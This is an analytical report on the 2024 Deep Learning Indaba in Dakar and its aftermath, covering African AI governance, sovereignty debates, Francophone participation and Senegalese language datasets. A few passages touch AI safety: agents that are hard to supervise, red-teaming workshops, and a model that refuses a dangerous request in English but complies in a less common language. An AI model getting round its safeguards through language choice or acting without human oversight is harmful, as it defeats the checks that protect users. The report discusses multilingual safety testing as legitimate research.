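On Saturday morning four half-day workshops ran at the same time, so nobody could attend both the regulation and safety workshops in full. Little is known about the regulation workshop, "AI Regulation in Africa: Rationale, Considerations, and Way Forward", beyond its title. The word "rationale" suggests that the speakers meant to discuss whether to regulate as well as how. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024) proposes basing AI legislation on the data protection rules that about 36 of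 Africa's 54 countries already had. That would help with problems such as the unauthorised use of voice recordings, but less with systems that fail dangerously without handling personal data.

"Envisioning Humans in a Safe, AI Future" began with an introduction to MLCommons and ways to join its work. A panel called "Seeking Safer Spaces with AI Tools" then addressed how such tools could make environments safer and more inclusive, and researchers talked about their work afterwards. Google Research also listed Jessica Theodat as a keynote speaker. In the panel, at least, "safe" seems to have meant that people could take part without harm or exclusion. This could include protection from online harassment and other misuse, but the panellists' arguments are not on record.

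The closing panel of the Indaba discussed keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves what a system does. This is the closest the meeting is known to have come to discussing the problem of control. Five days earlier, Karim Beguir had told attendees that agents were the future. A person can check an agent's work only if the agent pauses for approval or works slowly enough to follow.

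### An earlier workshop in South Africa

Loss of control had come up in the Indaba's network before. Effective Altruism UCT, a student group at the University of Cape Town, had organised a workshop on AI safety for IndabaX South Africa in 2023, which it announced in *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023). Jonas Kgomo was to survey AI safety work in Africa, Zainab Chirwa to speak on governance and Benjamin Sturgeon to introduce technical safety research. Kgomo had founded a small laboratory to train Africans in AI alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the goals people intend. Sturgeon was trying to measure how much agency AI systems have.

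The difference probably owes a lot to who organised each event. The Cape Town group belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long given attention to catastrophic risks from AI. The Center for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, supported the workshop, and Sturgeon had a grant from the movement's Long Term Future Fund. The Dakar organisers were mostly lawyers, language researchers and dataset builders, and they chose problems they already faced in their work. Both events drew on foreign money and ideas.

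### Whom the work serves

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Abeba Birhane, an Indaba organiser who had chaired its awards programme. She is a cognitive scientist who studies the harms of large datasets and models, and was already known there as a sceptic. According to TrustAI's *Keynote Announcement* (2023), her keynote at a workshop in Accra was titled "Larger isn't always better". In October 2024 the Indaba published her letter, *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans* (2024).

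Birhane praised the Dakar meeting as "electrifying" and asked the community to criticise itself. She argued that many promised benefits of AI remain only possibilities, while the harms are real. The harms she cited included the reinforcement of social injustice, heavy use of energy and water, "borderline illegal" data collection, and exploited labour. African communities often suffer most when systems fail. She asked members what distinguished their work from the global trend, and whether it met local needs or only appeared to while "serving authoritarian regimes or big tech industries".

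Her letter calls for reflection and gives no figures, so it cannot support her broad claim that most deployed systems fall short of their promises. But her question about who benefits does not depend on that claim, and it applies to events in Dakar such as Meta's translation contest. Entrants gained experience and a chance at a prize, and Twi speakers may one day have a better translator. Meta gained attention for its models, as well as ideas for improving them in a language where it had little data.

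The organisers had argued for partnership before the letter appeared, and did so again afterwards without mentioning her. In the press release, they said that international partnerships often go "above and beyond fiscal sponsorship". France's ambassador, Christine Fages, added that AI would drive economic development. The Deep Learning Indaba's impact report gives examples of these partnerships. Google DeepMind staff held about 20 mock job interviews, and several companies and institutes sent people to the 12 mentoring sessions. CISPA offered a year's mentoring to a woman who won a poster prize. InstaDeep announced research fellowships for up to three participants, and described its support as a way to empower African talent.

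These offers helped the people who received them, but they were few for a meeting of 617 people. The stronger argument for sponsors is that their money helped pay for travel and accommodation, without which many students could not have come. Neither point answers Birhane's criticism, because a company can help people while benefiting from training future employees and users of its products.

Some evidence suggests that sponsors did not control the agenda. The organisers chose the workshops through an open call. They also filled six of the 11 practicals from more than 40 community proposals, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Practicals* (2024) page, and published Birhane's letter on their website. But a community can choose its topics freely and still depend on foreign companies for models, computers and jobs.

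### From partnership to sovereignty

By August 2026 that dependence had become a central subject of the Indaba. The Deep Learning Indaba (2026) received 67 proposals for workshops and sessions, accepted 22 and grouped them under the heading "Sovereign African AI". Its published list has only 20 different titles because two appear twice. One workshop was about building agents in Africa without depending on the most advanced "frontier" models, which come mostly from large foreign companies. Another, on intellectual property, continued the discussion of licensing from Dakar.

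Hellina Hailu Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, described a workshop she helped organise on what sovereignty would require. She works at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which Birhane founded, and was continuing Birhane's line of criticism. Participants argued that control over data is not enough. They said Africans would also need a say over computing, storage, research, policy and funding, and that local communities would need to gain economically.

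Participants disagreed about how African countries should develop their technology. Some pointed to China and India, where governments had invested heavily in it. Others replied that this progress had harmed people and the environment, and that African developers should be allowed to grow more slowly with their communities. Some wanted African businesses and investors to replace Western funders. That would reduce dependence on Western money, but African investors may also want quick returns. State funding carries a different risk. Birhane's letter had warned against serving authoritarian regimes as well as large companies, and a government that owns its data centres can use them for surveillance.

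Nigatu also asked what makes AI African. Participants named relationships, cultural expression and communal life as values. By that standard, she wrote, merely adding African languages to a large data collection is "borderline theatrical". This standard is demanding for language researchers, many of whom regard more data as the first step towards any useful tool. She would ask them to show that speakers also share in the decisions and the income.

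Emezue, who had helped to organise the data workshop in Dakar, presented the African AI Atlas. His project had looked beyond the usual online repositories and found 7.5 times more African data than searches of those repositories had counted. Nigatu concluded that Western standards lead people to overlook much of what Africans produce. Data from outside the usual repositories also adds to the licensing problem, because it may have no clear terms of use.

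### African work on AI safety after Dakar

Researchers were meanwhile trying to define AI safety for the continent. The summary of the Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, and does not list loss of human control. Malicious use includes deepfakes in elections, surveillance and online violence against women. Malfunction includes unreliable results from models trained on Western data, and the wider effects include lost jobs in outsourcing and growing electronic waste.

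The Center found meaningful activity on AI safety in only five African states: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Senegal was not among them, although its AI strategy had promised safeguards such as an ethics committee. No African country had an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced systems and advises government.

The Center proposed an African institute, a yearly forum at the African Union, public education, governance based on human rights, and tests in at least 25 African languages. The language tests are perhaps the most practical of these proposals. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language less common in its training data, and developers who test only in English will miss this. African language researchers already have many of the skills needed to test for it.

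*Toward Collective Action* (Digital Watch, 2026) describes a February 2026 panel that debated which AI risks should come first. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but argued that the existential threats to Africa were immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and people's ability to make their own choices. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town described election disinformation that often targets women in politics, and warned that one person could now build agents to run such a campaign. His example suggests that the two sets of risks overlap, because the ability to act without supervision makes agents both useful to propagandists and harder to control.

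Okolo, who had been due to speak in Dakar on data rights, pointed out that databases of AI incidents record few cases from Africa, and that a search for "Africa" brings up results about African Americans. She mentioned automated grading systems that had caused problems for students at African universities. Without records of such incidents, governments cannot easily tell which harms are common or hold anyone responsible for them.

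Shock announced a scheme to share computing power among African universities, which could also help researchers test models. The 2026 Indaba then included a hands-on workshop on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly. Another workshop examined how language models are used to grade other models' answers, and whether those grades can be trusted in African settings.

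## Senegalese and Francophone machine learning during and after the meeting

Senegalese volunteers helped run the Dakar meeting, but most participants preferred English to French. None of the winners or runners-up for the meeting's four main awards worked at an institution in Francophone Africa. Over the next two years Senegal gained an open collection of speech in three national languages, a costly new digital plan and a programme with the Gates Foundation to spread the use of AI, though there is little evidence that the Indaba caused any of these.

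### French in Dakar

About 154 participants, a quarter of the total, were more comfortable communicating in French, according to the Deep Learning Indaba. The organisers offered French interpretation for the opening remarks, keynotes, award ceremony and talks by IndabaX representatives. The online programme does not mention interpretation for the poster sessions or the session on datasets and start-ups. French speakers could therefore follow the main talks, but many probably had to discuss their own research in English.

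Google DeepMind also piloted mock job interviews in French. These let candidates show technical knowledge that hesitant English might hide, but they are poor preparation for a job interview in English. DeepMind held only about 20 scheduled interviews in English and French combined, so few of the 154 can have had one.

### Where the award winners worked

The Indaba gives its main awards in four categories, each with a winner and a runner-up. In 2024 they worked or had studied at these institutions:

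| Award | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Alele-Williams, for a master's dissertation | University of Pretoria, South Africa | Stellenbosch University, South Africa |
| Thamsanqa Kambule, for a doctoral thesis | Rhodes University, South Africa | University of the Witwatersrand, South Africa |
| Cheikh Anta Diop, for early- to mid-career research | Addis Ababa University, Ethiopia | Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology, Tanzania |
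| Wangari Maathai, for impact | University of Eastern Africa Baraton, Kenya | Johannes Kepler University, Austria |

Six of the eight institutions are in South Africa, Kenya and Tanzania, where universities teach mainly in English. None of the eight is in Francophone Africa, even for the award named after a Senegalese historian.

Eight results are too few to establish a bias against Francophone institutions. If a quarter of equally strong candidates came from those institutions and the eight places were filled at random, the chance that none would appear is about 10% (0.75⁸). The real share of Francophone candidates is unknown because the organisers did not publish nominations by country. If it was very low, the problem arose before judging.

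Readers also cannot infer a researcher's first language or origin from the location of their institution. Annine Duclaire Kenne, the runner-up at an institution in Austria, worked on temperature forecasts for West Africa.

Two of the seven people named in the Deep Learning Indaba's 2026 awards worked in Francophone Africa, and both were runners-up. They were Imen Habibi of the University of Manouba in Tunisia and Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou of the Chad AI Network. Abounounou had run two editions of IndabaX Chad, and his project had gathered more than 68,000 transcribed audio clips in dialects of the Sara language family. IndabaX is meant to produce careers like his, though the Indaba was not necessarily responsible for it.

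### Half of the national meetings

French-speaking countries were much better represented among the national meetings. Of the 47 countries the Deep Learning Indaba selected for 2024, 22 were Francophone under a broad definition, which counts any country where French is an official language or a main language of higher education and administration. This includes Algeria, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia, but not Mauritius, where English is the main language of administration.

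Six of the 47 meetings did not happen as planned, although the organisers counted only three. The entries for the Central African Republic, Mauritius and Sierra Leone describe organisational problems in almost the same words, so the organisers may have counted only those. Excluding all six leaves 41 meetings, including one that Equatorial Guinea held late, in January 2025. Twenty-one of the 41 (51%) were in Francophone countries.

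Under a stricter rule that counts only countries where French was an official language in 2024, the total is 15 of the 41 meetings, or 37%. This rule excludes the four North African countries above, as well as Burkina Faso and Mali, which had recently reduced French to a working language.

By the organisers' estimates, the 21 meetings drew about 3,550 people out of 7,600, counting "more than 300" as 300. They averaged 169 people, compared with 203 at the other meetings.

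Francophone countries held about half of the national meetings, while a quarter of the people at the Dakar meeting preferred French. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many people from Francophone countries are comfortable in English. Still, a lack of local organisers does not seem to be the main obstacle to Francophone participation. The number of people from each country who applied to the main event, and the number accepted, would be more useful.

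### Senegal's own community

The organisers welcomed members of GalsenAI as a community for the first time in 2024, six years after the group was founded. Individual members had attended before, including Djiba in 2019. More than ten community groups presented their work during the week. LAfricaMobile, a communications company with offices in Dakar, worked with the Indaba on tutorials for developers, as did Meta.

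In November, two months after the Indaba, an estimated 300 people attended IndabaX Senegal on the same UAM campus, making it one of the five largest Francophone meetings of the year. The Indaba may have helped attendance, since the university had just hosted an event twice the size and more people had heard of the programme. But Senegal had held an IndabaX as early as 2019, and the organisers gave no attendance figures for earlier years, so it is unclear whether interest had grown.

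### Research on Senegal's languages

Senegalese researchers were building language datasets before the meeting. *Kallaama*, a paper from April 2024, introduced transcribed Wolof, Pulaar and Serer recordings about farming, including 55 hours in Wolof. The researchers released the data under an open licence that requires users to credit the source.

Their work also shows how a language with some data gains an advantage over one with none. The researchers wanted to train a model to predict a word's pronunciation from its spelling, which can help a speech recognition system match sounds to words. They could do this only for Wolof, because an earlier project had produced a Wolof pronunciation dictionary and they found none for Pulaar or Serer.

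*Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on six national languages: Wolof, Pulaar, Serer, Diola (or Joola), Mandinka and Soninke. Its lead author, Derguene Mbaye, chaired the Indaba's local committee. The team searched Google Scholar for each language and task, followed citations in both directions, and then looked through the publications of active researchers. They also collected datasets and technical reports from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where much of the community's practical work appears.

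Researchers in Senegal had produced 42% of the publications, researchers elsewhere in Africa 19%, and researchers outside the continent 39%. The local share is higher than one might expect for a field short of money and computers. Searching the complete publication lists of active researchers may have raised that share somewhat, if most of those researchers were Senegalese.

Local researchers led on tasks that need close knowledge of a language, such as grammatical analysis, dictionaries and spell checking, while international teams led on speech recognition, machine translation and large language models. The survey found no local papers on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of text.

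The imbalance between the six languages is larger still. These are the numbers of differently named datasets in the selection that Mbaye and colleagues published:

| Language | Text datasets | Speech datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 20 | 9 |
| Pulaar | 6 | 3 |
| Serer | 0 | 2 |
| Soninke | 1 | 1 |
| Diola | 0 | 1 |
| Mandinka | 0 | 1 |

Wolof leads partly because more than 80% of Senegalese speak it as a first or second language. But Serer, with over a million speakers in Senegal and Gambia, has no text dataset in the table. The one Soninke text collection has fewer than 70 lines.

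Collecting more text from the internet is difficult because a program must first identify each page's language, and the team found no reliable tool for doing this with national languages other than Wolof. Pages in Serer may then be missed or added to another language's collection, which introduces errors into any translation system trained on that collection.

Schools are part of the explanation, because they taught whole generations only in French. Few speakers therefore follow the official spelling of their own language, and the same word may appear online in several forms. City dwellers also mix French into their Wolof. A bilingual teaching programme had reached 7,325 of the country's 11,181 elementary schools, but it doesn't continue beyond that level, and it will take years to affect what people write online.

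*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) relies largely on translation to make up for the lack of Wolof text. The researchers assembled about 223,000 Wolof examples to adapt existing models, about two-thirds of them translated from four English datasets. Translation provides much more training text, but that text keeps the subjects and assumptions of the English originals. A model trained this way might answer fluently in Wolof but lack information about Senegalese farming or law.

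According to Mbaye and colleagues, research on these languages was entirely local until 2019. Collaboration with other African researchers began around 2021, and the research grew faster from 2022, when large international projects started to include Wolof and Pulaar. The team credited volunteers in GalsenAI and Masakhane with much of the open data collection. These changes all came before the Indaba met in Dakar in September 2024, and there is no sign that the meeting had a separate effect.

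### Kiriku Voice and France's part in it

Kiriku Voice was the largest open speech project after the meeting. AI Hub Senegal, which Djiba leads, presented the project's results at a ceremony in Dakar on 16 October 2026 with the French embassy and Vie Publique Sénégal, a civic information platform. The newspaper Le Soleil covered the ceremony, and allAfrica republished its article as *Kiriku Voice Challenge* (2026).

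The partners had collected and annotated 210 hours of speech in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer with the Centre de linguistique appliquée de Dakar. Of these, 150 were for speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and 60 were for speech synthesis, which does the reverse. They used the recordings to develop a model for each task and published the models, data and tests on Hugging Face for anyone to use.

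Le Soleil did not break down the hours by language. An equal split would give each language 50 hours for speech recognition, slightly less than *Kallaama* already had for Wolof. The gain would be greatest for Serer, which has few other recordings. Neither Le Soleil nor the press agency APS reported error rates, so it is not clear how well the models recognize speech from people outside the recordings.

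The organisers then invited teams to build prototypes with the data. They received 74 applications and chose 15 teams, ten of which became finalists. The prototypes included tools to explain school subjects in national languages and to provide health information. Three teams were to share just over two million CFA francs, or about $3,600, and receive one or two months of support, which is enough to improve a prototype but not to run a service. Djiba asked companies and public institutions to help test the tools with real users.

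He also said that a shortage of computing power was holding developers back and asked for better access to it, according to APS's report, republished as allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The government's 2023 data strategy had already called for opening the national supercomputer to start-ups.

France had been involved throughout. In the Deep Learning Indaba's press release of August 2024, Ambassador Christine Fages said that France was already working with Senegal's AI community. It did so mainly through Sen Hub IA, which the embassy and the digital ministry had launched that May. Kiriku Voice belonged to the same programme, so its institutional origin predates the Indaba by four months. Djiba's role in both projects links them, but he had been active in Senegalese AI for years before either began.

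At the ceremony, Aymar Prigent, the embassy's attaché for innovation and the digital economy, said that AI that does not work in local languages automatically excludes their speakers. He praised the project as a step towards "sovereign" AI. France was thus helping to make technology usable for Senegalese people who do not speak French. The open licence limits France's control over the results, because Senegalese developers can keep using the data if the embassy leaves. However, someone would still have to pay for further data collection.

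### The New Deal Technologique

President Faye launched a digital strategy, the New Deal Technologique, in February 2025. It runs to 2034 and has a budget of 1,105 billion CFA francs, or about $2 billion. Njoya and Quenum (2025) report in *Gates Foundation Commits Over $10 Million to Senegal's Tech New Deal* that by September 2025 officials had identified 950 billion and still needed 155 billion. According to Bassene (2026), in *New Deal Technologique*, the digital minister, Samba Diouf, was still raising money for priority projects on a visit to Washington in July 2026.

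AI became more prominent as the plan developed. According to allAfrica's *Le pays mise sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the government presented a "Senegal AI Factory" in Tokyo, which it hopes will attract investment and make the country an African centre for AI. On 8 September 2026 the prime minister, Ahmadou Alhaminou Mohamed Lo, said AI would be at the centre of digital projects, alongside a "sovereign cloud" to keep the state's sensitive data on Senegalese soil. The cloud would give the government more control over its data, but would not automatically provide the specialised chips that Djiba's developers need to train models.

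Lo gave no detailed timetable for AI. He promised that no project would start before its studies were complete, its funding secure and its impact demonstrated. Ba (2026) reported in *Cloud souverain et IA* that Lo would rather announce fifteen projects and deliver twelve than announce fifty and deliver six. The rule is sensible for a government with a funding gap, but it could hold back experimental projects, whose impact is hard to demonstrate in advance.

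Two weeks later the ministry held a workshop on a national plan for getting more value from data, with support from Smart Africa and the German agency GIZ. Both had helped draft the data strategy in March 2023. Koussa (2026) reports in *Données et IA* that participants validated the new plan, but the ministry still had to revise it before finalizing it.

### The AI Scaling Hub

On 29 October 2026 the government and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar. It is meant to take AI tools from trials to widespread use, especially in health and farming, and to bring together researchers, companies and students. *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l’IA* (Ba, 2026) describes two other parts of the partnership: a secure digital identity for every citizen and a unit to oversee the state's digital projects. In September 2025 the foundation had promised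 more than $10 million for all three. That is about half a percent of the New Deal's budget, though it may matter more for AI than for the plan as a whole. In July 2026 the foundation also gave Sénégal Numérique $1.5 million for digital public infrastructure (Gates Foundation, *Senegal Numérique (SENUM-SA)*, 2026).

Senegal's AI hub is more likely the result of a Gates Foundation programme across four countries than of the Indaba. Faye and Bill Gates first discussed cooperation on AI at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2024, only weeks after the meeting in Dakar, but the foundation was preparing similar hubs elsewhere. It granted $7.4 million to Rwanda's, according to its *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) page, and promised up to $7.5 million for Nigeria's, according to Digital Watch's *Nigeria launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation*. When Rwanda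 signed its agreement, talks about hubs in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria were already under way, the Bantu Gazette reported. An active AI community may have made Senegal a more attractive partner, and the Indaba made that community easier to see, but no one involved has publicly given this reason.

### Present in the uses, absent from the decisions

Ndiaye Dia, the founder of the Institut des Algorithmes du Sénégal, told APS in an interview that Africa is present in AI as a testing ground, a supplier of data and a market, but absent where people decide how systems work, what values they follow and what they are for. allAfrica republished the interview on 5 October as *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Responding to a saying that the United States creates, China imitates and Europe regulates, Dia said that Africa does none of these and does not even adapt existing technology to its own needs.

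Dia also wants Africans to use AI more ambitiously. He compared using it to write emails and make pictures to taking a plane only to look out of the window. Governments could use AI to process building permits, spot irregularities in public contracts and decide where teachers and health workers are most needed. Dia co-founded the generative AI start-up Jàngat.ai, so he has a commercial interest in such uses.

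His claim about adaptation is too strong. In Kiriku Voice, a Senegalese organisation and a Senegalese linguistics centre helped build models for local languages and gave them to local developers. Researchers in Senegal also produced the largest share of the work in Mbaye's survey. The claim about basic technology is closer to the truth, since the survey found no local papers on pre-training and Djiba's developers lacked the computers for it.

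The evidence on governance is mixed. Senegal co-chaired a session of the global AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 (Ndongo, *Dialogue mondial sur l'IA*, 2026). APS reported that Diouf also spoke there for a network of centres that train people in AI (republished by allAfrica as *IA*, 2026). Kenya and Saudi Arabia had started the network, and its members included Ethiopia, Guinea, Niger and Rwanda. African governments therefore took part in the discussion and helped set part of its agenda. But Diouf was asking other countries, companies and donors for money and expertise, and the network had no power over what AI companies build.

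The Scaling Hub fits Dia's description better. Senegal's government agreed to it and can influence which tools it supports, but the foundation was funding similar hubs in Rwanda and Nigeria, with health and farming among their priorities. How well the description fits depends largely on who will choose the projects in Dakar and whether Senegalese officials can reject one that the foundation prefers.

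Dia's own proposals carry a similar risk. If ministries used foreign models to process permits or assign teachers, they would depend on foreign companies for much more than emails. A company could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how the model behaves, which might stop a public service from working. His proposals would therefore increase the dependence he criticises, unless Senegal could also test the models, run them on its own computers and replace them when necessary.
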